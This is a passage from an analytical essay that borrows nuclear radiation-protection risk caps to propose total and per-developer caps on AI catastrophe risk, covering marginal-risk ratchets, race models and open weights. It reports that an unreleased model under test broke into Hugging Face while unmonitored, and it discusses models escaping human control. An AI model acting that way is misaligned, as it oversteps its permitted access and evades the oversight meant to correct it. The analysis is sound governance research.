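ONR also sets accident frequencies by dose for people off the site. At the basic safety level, a facility may have accidents that could give someone 1 to 10 mSv once in 10 years, 10 to 100 mSv once in 100 years, and 100 to 1,000 mSv once in 1,000 years. Dose and probability appear separately, as the ICRP suggests. But each tenfold increase in dose requires only a tenfold reduction in frequency, so these levels give a rare large dose no more weight than a single figure combining dose and probability would.

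Yearly figures can also hide short periods of high risk. Suppose a repair raises a neighbour's risk of death to a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the basic safety level, but takes only a month. Averaged over the year, the repair adds a risk of about 1 in 12,000, which is within the level. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a case that rests on such averaging, or on the short duration alone.

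### Several reactors and one cause

Goals for single reactors don't account for how accidents at different reactors are related. Suppose two reactors on one site each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. But if a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from an earthquake that would wreck both, the chance of a double accident is at least 1 in a million, 10,000 times higher, even though each reactor's own risk is unchanged.

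The expected number of accidents is 2 in 100,000 a year in both cases. Adding up the reactors' risks gives the right average whether or not the accidents are linked, but it doesn't show that some of them will happen together. The average itself is wrong if an accident at one reactor can cause another next door and the assessor treated each reactor as though it stood alone.

Both problems arose at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese power station with six reactors. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the station off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. The three reactors that had been running all melted down. Hydrogen from unit 3 then passed through shared pipework into the building of unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel at the time, and exploded there. Sharing equipment also helped, because the staff used one air-cooled generator that survived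 at unit 6 to cool units 5 and 6.

Commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Five cores were destroyed or badly damaged, three of them at Fukushima, which is one core per 4,000 reactor-years. Both rates are worse than the American benchmark of one per 10,000, though three accidents are a small sample and the reactors involved were of older designs.

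Before 2011, most assessments treated each reactor as if it were the only one on its site. Since then, the IAEA has published methods for assessing several units together, and Canada's regulator requires operators of multi-unit stations to account for how units affect one another. Assessors now look for events that would strike every unit, shared equipment, identical parts that might fail in the same way, and emergency crews who would have to respond to more than one unit at once. The work grows quickly with the number of reactors, because there are three possible combinations of core damage at a station with two reactors (either one or both) and 255 at a station with eight.

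A better assessment does not by itself lower the risk, and if the goal still applies to each reactor separately, an operator has no number to compare with the site's total. ONR's level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, however, covers a whole site, so a company that adds a second reactor has to keep the combined risk from both, including accidents that affect both at once, under the same 1 in 100,000.

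### When an accident harms a whole society

In the example of the two towns, a constraint on individual risk could not distinguish scattered cancers from the loss of a community. Societal risk criteria are meant to do so by limiting how often an accident may kill many people. ONR's figure for 100 or more deaths is one such criterion. For hazardous industry in general, British guidance suggests an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a single accident that kills 50 or more. The nuclear criterion is much stricter, even after accounting for its higher death threshold, and it also includes cancer deaths that would occur years later and far away.

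A criterion with one threshold doesn't account for how far an accident exceeds it. Suppose one site has a 1.2 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 100 people, and another has a 0.9 in 100,000 chance a year of one that kills 10,000. The first site fails and the second passes, although the expected number of deaths is 75 times higher at the second. Some regulators outside the nuclear industry address this by drawing a line on a graph that lowers the permitted frequency as the number of deaths rises.

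Whoever draws the line must decide how steep to make it. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as ten that kill 100 each. A steeper line counts the large accident as worse. Critics object that this values a person's life more highly if they die alongside many others. The best reply is that a disaster can destroy things that the same number of separate deaths would not, such as a town, its hospitals and people's trust in the authorities. But it would be more honest to count those losses directly than to represent them by giving the deaths extra weight.

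The number of deaths is itself uncertain. On the linear model, an accident that gave 1 million people 2 mSv each would cause 100 deaths and count towards ONR's criterion. Each person's chance of dying from it would be at most 1 in 10,000, and the total comes from multiplying small doses by a large population, which the ICRP warns against.

A criterion limited to radiation deaths can also miss almost all of the harm from an accident. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes after the Fukushima accident. Fukushima Prefecture attributes over 2,000 deaths to the hardships of evacuation and displacement after the disaster, while the Japanese government has attributed only one death, from lung cancer, to radiation. The ICRP recognises that a major accident also contaminates land and makes controls on food necessary, but its risk constraints cover only the risk of death to an individual.

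ONR's draft also has a requirement that does not depend on counting deaths. Operators should show that accidents with large or early releases are "practically eliminated", meaning either physically impossible or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. A large release here is one that would call for protective measures with no clear limit in time or area, so the requirement would cover an evacuation like the one at Fukushima. This standard is vaguer, because someone still has to decide how unlikely such an accident must be.

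### The missing cap on a fleet

No country appears to cap the combined accident risk of all its reactors. If ten British sites each just met the basic safety level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, the country would face about a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, or about 1% over a century. With twenty such sites, the chance over a century would be about 2%, even though every site would still comply.

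Distance usually keeps routine doses from adding up in this way, but it doesn't keep accident risks from adding up for society. A national government has to deal with an accident wherever in the country it happens, so each new site adds its full accident risk to the national total.

The British authorities have at least considered the total risk from multiple reactors. In 1988 the energy secretary told Parliament that the Health and Safety Commission thought the risk levels proposed for new stations should be tolerable for the whole "present and proposed" programme of pressurised-water reactors, provided that strict regulation continued (Hansard, 1988). According to The Independent, the Health and Safety Executive later calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors would together be about as likely to kill hundreds of people as the chemical storage complex on Canvey Island in Essex.

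Both judgements were about a programme of a certain size. Neither required anyone to stop building, or to tighten the standard for each site, once the programme grew beyond that size.

A government could keep the national risk of an accident below 1 in 10,000 a year by dividing that figure among its sites. This works even if accidents are linked, because the chance of at least one is never more than the sum of the sites' separate chances, provided that each site's figure includes accidents that begin elsewhere. The government would have to divide the figure again whenever a company applied to build on a new site. It would also need a separate rule for accidents that strike several sites at once, since the sum does not measure how severe they would be. Without a cap, the national risk depends on how many reactors companies choose to build and regulators agree to license, one at a time.

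## What would count as dose, source and exposed person for AI

AI developers are more like an uncapped fleet of reactors than neighbouring chimneys, because each adds some chance of a rare disaster and society as a whole bears the combined risk.

A search of research preprints found no proposal to regulate AI with the ICRP's two caps. *Artificial Intelligence and radiation protection* (Andresz, Zéphir and colleagues, 2023) covers both fields, but it discusses machine learning as a tool for radiation protection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) comes closer. It draws on nuclear power, aviation, shipping and rocket launches for ways to define how much AI risk is too much, and applies the answer to a single company's decisions to train or release a system. The mapping of dose, source and exposed person onto AI and the worked examples are therefore this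 reference's own analysis.

### A yearly probability in place of a dose

The ICRP's risk constraint fits an AI catastrophe better than its dose constraint does, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, whereas a nuclear plant's neighbour receives a little radiation every year. The constraint would cap the probability that one developer's systems cause harm above a stated severity within a year. A total cap would limit the same probability for all developers combined.

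Everyone would have to estimate the risk of harm at the same level of severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's AI law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The same system could have a very different probability of causing each of these, so it would not make sense to add one company's estimate to another's. German regulators had the same problem when they tried to add pessimistic dose estimates to realistic ones.

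Effective dose applies agreed weights to a measurable quantity. AI also has measurable quantities, such as the computing power used to train a model and the model's scores on capability tests. Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly for picking out models that need a closer look. Test scores are a better proxy, but there are no agreed weights for converting either into a probability of catastrophe.

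### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Reactor engineers have decades of failure records. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI has few past incidents to learn from, that researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and that nobody may have thought of some of the worst outcomes. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

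The Health Protection Agency left accidental digging into buried waste out of its risk total for a similar reason, and the ICRP wanted a separate approach for theft and sabotage. Much of the risk from AI comes from deliberate acts by criminals, terrorists or hostile states. If regulators followed the radiation precedent strictly, they would leave those acts out of the total, which would omit much of what they are worried about.

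Developers can also misjudge their own systems. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledged how hard it is to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

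One reply is to ask experts. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a danger into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the material, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to steer the final number. But errors multiply along with the probabilities, so the final number can be far off even when no assessor is badly wrong. If each of five assessors gives their step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the estimate for the whole attack is about 3%. If the true figure for each step is 70%, the true chance of the attack is about 17%, more than five times as high.

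Another reply is to regulate what AI systems can do instead of the risk they pose. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would derive these thresholds from risk. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how an AI system could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, because tests of ability are much less uncertain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also acknowledges that reliable risk estimates are lacking, so it sets its thresholds conservatively.

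Capability thresholds are sensible for a single company, but capability levels can't be added together, which is the property that makes effective dose useful. If ten developers each have a model just below a threshold, the threshold gives no information about their total risk, because the result would be the same for one developer or a hundred.

### Numbers for cyberattacks, none for biology

The remaining reply is to build a quantitative model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for criminal misuse of AI in cyberattacks. For each type of attack they calculate

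expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

once with AI and once without, and take the difference. Adding up the differences gives the harm due to AI.

One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To judge what AI adds, it uses a test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged fewer than two steps, on a smaller computing budget than later models had. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was completing the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

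Anterola and colleagues conclude that to keep the expected extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. That implies public access would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year. This figure is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, and uncertainty in the baseline alone means it could be anywhere from $13 billion to $133 billion. The other inputs, including how much each form of release exposes the public, are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. Public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines, but whether restricted access does depends on the assumptions.

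To cap catastrophic risk, a model would need to estimate how likely very large losses are. This expected annual loss doesn't show that, however precise the estimate. An expected $67 billion a year could come from 67,000 attacks that cost $1 million each, none of them a catastrophe, or from a 1 in 10 chance of a single $670 billion disaster.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any defensible estimate for biological weapons. They did not estimate harm from AI that automates AI research, and instead proposed watching for a jump in the rate of progress. The estimates are therefore best where there are many past incidents, and missing where a single event might kill the most people.

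Measurement would not settle the level of the cap either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The objection is strong, but it counts most against a rule that depends on exact figures. If the cap were 1 in 10,000 a year and every credible estimate lay between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, regulators could conclude that the risk exceeded the cap without knowing which estimate was right. Radiation limits also rest on a coefficient that could be off by a factor of two or more. Records of hundreds of thousands of workers put some bounds on that error, but nothing comparable does so for AI.

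### What to treat as one source

A source is anything that causes exposure and that someone can manage as one unit. For AI, four units are plausible, and companies already use versions of most of them:

| Unit | What a bound on it would capture | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | How people get access to a system | Harm during training and testing |
| Training run | Danger before release | How the company later releases the result |
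| Model | The abilities that tests measure | Several models, each just under the bound |
| Developer | All of a company's systems, released or internal | Risk passed to a subsidiary or customer |

OpenAI applies its framework mainly to deployments, including new frontier models, major changes such as releasing a model for download, and some systems used only inside the company. This is reasonable because the same model is more dangerous when anyone can modify it than when a company screens its users. But the model that broke into Hugging Face did so before any release. In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic comes nearest to treating the developer as the unit. Every three to six months it publishes a report that gives an overall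 assessment of the risk from all its public models and its riskier internal ones.

If a risk limit applies to a small unit, such as a single model, a company can avoid it by splitting its work into more units. Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and a company wants to sell a general-purpose agent with a risk of 3 in 10,000. The agent exceeds the limit, so the company trains separate models for programming, laboratory work and finance, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000. All three are allowed, and together they expose the public to the same risk as the agent would have. The company could do something similar by dividing a long training run into short ones or by releasing a large upgrade as a series of small ones.

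England closes this gap for nuclear sites with a second constraint on the discharges from a whole site, however many new units it contains. The equivalent for AI is a bound on the developer. A regulator could also set smaller bounds for smaller units, such as individual models. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Dividing a total limit works for launches because the number of dangers is known, but an AI company can always train another model.

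For these reasons the developer seems the best unit for a constraint, provided that the regulator counts all companies under common control as one. Even then, some risks are hard to assign to a single developer. One company may supply a model that another turns into an autonomous agent, or a criminal may use one developer's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code. If neither model would have been enough alone, the risk comes from the combination. Radiation protection avoids this problem by assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose, so each source's contribution can be calculated separately.

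### When a developer releases the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can copy the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow open weights to count for more exposure than a service open to the public.

Once a model's weights are published, the result looks much like an existing exposure situation, such as contaminated land, where dose limits do not apply. But the developer chose to publish them, so until publication it was a planned exposure situation. If regulators reclassified the model afterwards, its risk would stop counting towards the developer's constraint just as the developer lost control of it. A company close to its constraint could then make room for a new system by publishing the weights of an old one.

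Radiation protection by convention counts 50 years of internal dose in the year of intake. Regulators could likewise count all the future risk from a developer's weights in the year of release. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and took ten years to become harmless or obsolete, it would count as 1 in 10,000. A service with the same annual risk that the company could switch off after a year would count for a tenth of that. It would be hard to estimate how long a model would remain a risk, because better defences could make an old model safer and new tools could make it more dangerous.

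Model weights that were already public when the scheme began are a true existing situation. The authorities could still reduce the harm, for instance by strengthening computer security. If they left this risk out of the total, the cap would cover only part of the risk people face, just as the 1 mSv limit covers only part of their radiation exposure. Including it might use up the cap before anyone had trained a new model.

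### Everyone is exposed to every developer

Distance protects most people from most nuclear plants, and many total doses stay low because, as the German argument goes, nobody can be in two places at once. Neither limit applies to AI, because companies sell their services worldwide and, as Koessler and colleagues note, the harm could occur anywhere. For a catastrophe that affected the whole world, each person's total would be the combined risk from all developers. Regulators would not need a representative person, and they could not presume, as the ICRP does, that one source dominates.

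When everyone is equally exposed, the ICRP's fairness argument for constraints no longer applies. The reason for a per-developer constraint is then to leave room for the other developers under the overall limit, as with the ten plants whose discharges mix completely. The benefits may still be very uneven, since a company's shareholders profit from its products while bearing about the same risk as a farmer who has never used them. A more limited catastrophe, such as an attack on one country's power grid, would also make exposure somewhat unequal.

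A cap for AI should limit the probability of a disaster, as Britain's safety level for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people does. It would be a mistake to copy the ICRP's risk constraint for an individual member of the public, which is 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed 1% of humanity. Each person's annual risk of dying would be 1 in 100,000, which meets the constraint, but the disaster would kill about 80 million people.

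### What company frameworks cover now

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the frameworks that companies have since published as the industry's attempts to define which capabilities would trigger such safeguards. The research organisation METR compared 12 company policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

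The thresholds differ a good deal. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks, "High" and "Critical", based on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one, based on the harm a model would add. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever settling on a threshold.

Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, and the company decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated the Astra model "Critical" for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no probability that would count as sufficient. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)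 links to both Astra and the breach.

Each framework covers only one company's systems. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The version in effect from February 2026 dropped that commitment, saying that the overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". The argument for a total cap starts from the same point. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

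### How the total can rise while every company complies

Both companies also allow arguments from marginal risk, the difference a system makes to risk compared with a chosen baseline, so the result depends heavily on which baseline they choose. For its "High" biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' deployments. Anthropic may argue that its systems matter less given the risks that others unavoidably pose. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose.

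With a moving baseline, the total can ratchet upward:

1. AI systems already on the market carry a combined risk of 10 in 10,000 a year. Company A releases a model that raises it to 11, and considers an increase of 1 acceptable.
2. Company B compares its own model with a world that now includes A's. It also adds 1, and the total reaches 12.
3. Company C does the same, and the total reaches 13.
4. A measures its next model against 13, so its earlier contribution has become part of the background.

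If each company releases two such models a year, the total reaches 40 in 10,000 after five years, four times its starting level. Company A alone has added 10 in 10,000, although no company has added more than 1 in 10,000 in any single decision.

Each estimate in this example is correct, and their sum, taken in order of release, equals the increase in the total. The problem is that nobody adds them up or compares the sum with a cap.

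Estimates of marginal risk can mislead when companies decide at the same time. Suppose A and B each have a model that would create a 1 in 1,000 risk, and that a second such model would add almost nothing because attackers need only one. A expects B to release, so it estimates its own marginal risk as near zero. B reasons the same way about A. Both release, and the public faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, although each company estimated that it was adding almost none. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

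If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own safeguards, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. These conditions keep OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than the least careful company. They would not stop several companies from each lowering their safeguards to just above that company's level, in steps that each add too little risk to count as meaningful.

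A nuclear plant's constraint applies to the dose the plant itself gives, and the plant cannot claim a looser constraint because its neighbours already receive a dose from elsewhere. In his ICRP memorandum, Clarke even rejected the idea that natural background radiation justifies adding more.

The ratchet is so far more an argument about incentives than a documented history. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen, but it had already changed its policy in anticipation. GovAI, an AI governance institute, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that talk of an AI arms race has already displaced the levels of risk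 that society accepts elsewhere, though it examines how people justify decisions and does not measure risk.

### The case for marginal risk

If others already offer an equivalent system, a company that withholds its own does not lower the total risk and only denies people the benefits. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. This argument may be correct even though it suits a company that wants to continue.

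A bound on all cyberattacks would also hold developers responsible for harm they did not cause, because criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI. For dangers that predate AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the absolute increase due to AI, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This supports a baseline without AI, which the ratchet cannot move, rather than one that includes last month's models.

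GovAI thinks, on balance, that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave in place promises it will not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending Anthropic's change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic limits its own use of the marginal-risk argument. When marginal risk is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report, which must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors'. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model has contained the catastrophic risk, it will match their protection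 or delay its own work. These commitments do restrain Anthropic, but the company itself judges whether their conditions are met.

The case is good for a company acting alone, which has to take its competitors' releases as given. It is much weaker for a regulator with authority over all the companies, because the regulator can decide whether companies A and B may both release and can compare each release with a world in which neither happens.

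## Dividing a total cap among AI developers

Even a regulator with authority over every AI developer would have to decide how much risk each may contribute. Suppose a government caps the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined here as at least a million deaths, at 1 in 10,000 a year. It also sets a per-developer constraint at 30% of the cap, the ratio of the ICRP's usual 0.3 mSv constraint to its 1 mSv limit. The scheme's figures are illustrative.

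Let one unit of risk be a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe in a year. The cap is then 100 units, and the constraint on each developer is 30. Three developers at the constraint add up to 90 units, which is under the cap, but ten add up to 300, three times the cap, even though each complies.

### How separate risks combine

The cap applies to the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. Adding the developers' risks slightly overstates that chance, because it counts a year in which two developers each cause a catastrophe twice. If n developers each have a risk r, and their risks are independent, then

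total = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

because 1 − r is the chance that one developer gets through the year safely, and (1 − r)ⁿ is the chance that they all do. When r is small, the total is very close to n × r. For ten developers at the constraint it is 299.96 units rather than 300.

Real developers are unlikely to be independent, since they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people. But whatever the relation between their risks,

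largest single risk ≤ total ≤ sum of the risks

The total risk is at least as large as the riskiest developer's risk, because it includes every catastrophe that developer causes. It is at most the sum of the developers' individual risks, because that sum counts every catastrophic year at least once. If ten developers are each at the constraint of 30 units, the total is therefore between 30 and 300 units.

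If a regulator keeps the sum of the developers' risks at or below 100 units, the total risk is also at or below 100, however the risks are related. The linear no-threshold model serves a similar purpose for radiation, but scientists still dispute it, whereas the bound on total risk is a theorem of probability. The bound holds only if the right numbers go into the sum.

Keeping the sum of developers' risks under the cap is sufficient but not necessary to keep the total risk under it, and a developer might argue that the rule is too strict when everyone shares the same weakness. How much too strict depends on the weakness. Suppose ten developers rely on one safety method. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the method turns out to be flawed, and a flaw would give each developer a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each developer then has a risk of 30 units, for a sum of 300. If the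 flaw exists, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, so the total risk is 263 units, not much below the sum. If the flaw were much rarer but certain to cause a catastrophe at every developer, the total could be as low as 30 units, with each developer's risk still at 30. A regulator would have to know which case applied before relaxing the rule for developers that share a weakness.

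Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists links between developers that a regulator could look for, including shared model designs, overlapping training data, common cloud providers and common safety tests. The proposal borrows from the banking reforms after 2008, when regulators began to watch for risks building up across all banks as well as inside each one. If the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked on two companies' systems within a short time, that would be a sign of trouble. Shared safety tests could also make the summed risk estimate too low, since a test that misses a danger would lower all ten estimates at once.

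### A developer's risk depends on its rivals

The sum also treats each developer's risk as fixed, which it isn't if developers are racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI under a shared risk of disaster. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The risk the leader takes in a given year therefore depends partly on how close the other firm is.

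Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the prospects of all three, but the commercial prize tends to go to the first to finish. A developer that speeds up therefore gets the whole benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the added danger. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on speed that served their joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

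The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it as an input. The comparison between policies is more useful. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, while leaving them free to race, lowers the risk only to 54%. One developer slowing down alone also lowers the risk much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partially.

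The same scenario includes something close to a per-developer constraint. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. That figure is also a judgement, and the scenario's caps are evidently far looser than 30 units.

In the illustrative scheme, a newcomer can use up more of the cap than its own risk if its entry makes the other developers race. Suppose three developers have 30 units each and a fourth applies with 10. The sum would be exactly 100, so the regulator lets it in. The other three respond by speeding up, which raises each one's risk by a fifth, to 36 units, and the sum to 118. The bound still holds, but only for the risks after everyone has reacted, so the regulator would have to re-estimate all four after each entry or predict the reaction beforehand.

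Economic models disagree about whether more competitors make each one more reckless. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams can cut safety to finish first, and only the winner's AI matters. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, e is how much they mind losing to one another, and µ is how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. (The formula applies when µ is less than e × n.) With both e and µ at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The result can reverse if each team knows its own skill and skill counts for a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one.

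Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case, at least if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. A developer's gain from slightly loosening its safety restrictions is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.09 for ten, because a slight loosening is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals. In this model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer, so the total is at the lower end of the bound, where extra developers add no risk of their own.

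In Gan's model, the developers' hazards add up instead. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers, adding developers makes each one race harder. If each new developer adds a fixed hazard, individual developers may slow down, but the combined risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness matters, and there is no good way yet to tell which assumption is right. A cautious regulator would plan for the case in which hazards add up.

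Governments may face the same pressure when they choose the cap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Even if two governments each separately adopted the careful cap of 100 units, the worldwide total would be 200.

### Harm that belongs to no single developer

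Some risks arise only when several AI systems interact. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that if models from several companies escaped human control, they might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. If each developer assesses its own systems in isolation, no developer's estimate will include the risk from these interactions.

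The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of developers. Three developers form 3 pairs and ten form 45. If the interaction between each pair adds 1 unit of risk, three developers add only 3 units this way. Ten developers at 10 units each would already fill the 100-unit cap, and their interactions could raise the total to 145.

The sum becomes a safe upper bound again if each developer's share includes every catastrophe in which its systems play a part, because every AI catastrophe involves at least one developer's system. Each of the ten developers would then count for 19 units, its own 10 plus 1 for each of its nine pairings, and the sum would be 190. This overstates the total risk because it counts every pair twice.

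It also nearly doubles each developer's figure because of systems that the developer doesn't control and can't inspect. Only an authority with access to all the systems could make such an estimate. The authority would probably find it simpler to hold back part of the cap for interactions, say 20 units, and divide the other 80. But the size of that reserve would be a guess, and the reserve would have to grow as systems from different developers interacted more often.

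### What happens when the risk is high

Adding risks works well only while they are small. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and the first one built has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If the developers succeed or fail independently, the figures are:

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that everyone dies | Added by the last developer |
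|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 percentage points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 percentage points |

The three separate risks of 72% sum to 216%. The total is indeed below that, but so is every probability.

The third developer could truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 percentage points, and so could either of the others if it assumed that its two rivals would go ahead. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy with a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all the owners liable.

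A constraint on each developer's own risk avoids this excuse, because 72% exceeds any sensible constraint whatever the others do. If regulators need shares that add up to the total, they can use the Shapley value, one of several methods listed in Delegation Risk Framework's online guide *Quantified Risk Budgeting*. The Shapley value averages the risk a developer adds over every order in which the developers could have arrived. Each developer is equally likely to come first, second or third, adding 72, 14.4 or 2.9 percentage points, so its share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.9) / 3, or about 29.8%. The three shares add up to the total of 89.3%.

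At the scale of the illustrative cap, the order in which developers are counted hardly matters, since a developer with 30 units adds almost exactly 30 whether it comes first or last. Adding the risks would still be nearly exact if the cap were a hundred times looser. Ten independent developers, each with a risk of 0.1% a year, have a combined annual risk of 0.996%, compared with 1% when their individual risks are added.

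Some current estimates of AI risk are well above even that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. Even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the illustrative cap for one kind of risk alone. The experts may have been thinking of catastrophes that kill fewer than a million people, and the study acknowledges that bias may have inflated their answers. But even the slow, coordinated path in Gan's model has a 4% risk over 69 months, or about 0.7% a year, 70 times the cap.

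If figures like these are even roughly right, how regulators divide the cap doesn't matter, because the first developer alone would exceed it. Regulators would have to either stop the most dangerous work until the risk fell by a factor of about a hundred or openly adopt a much looser cap.

### Testing the assumptions behind radiation constraints

If the risk can be reduced enough for dividing the cap to make sense, would a fixed constraint of 30 units protect the cap, as the ICRP expects constraints to protect the dose limit?

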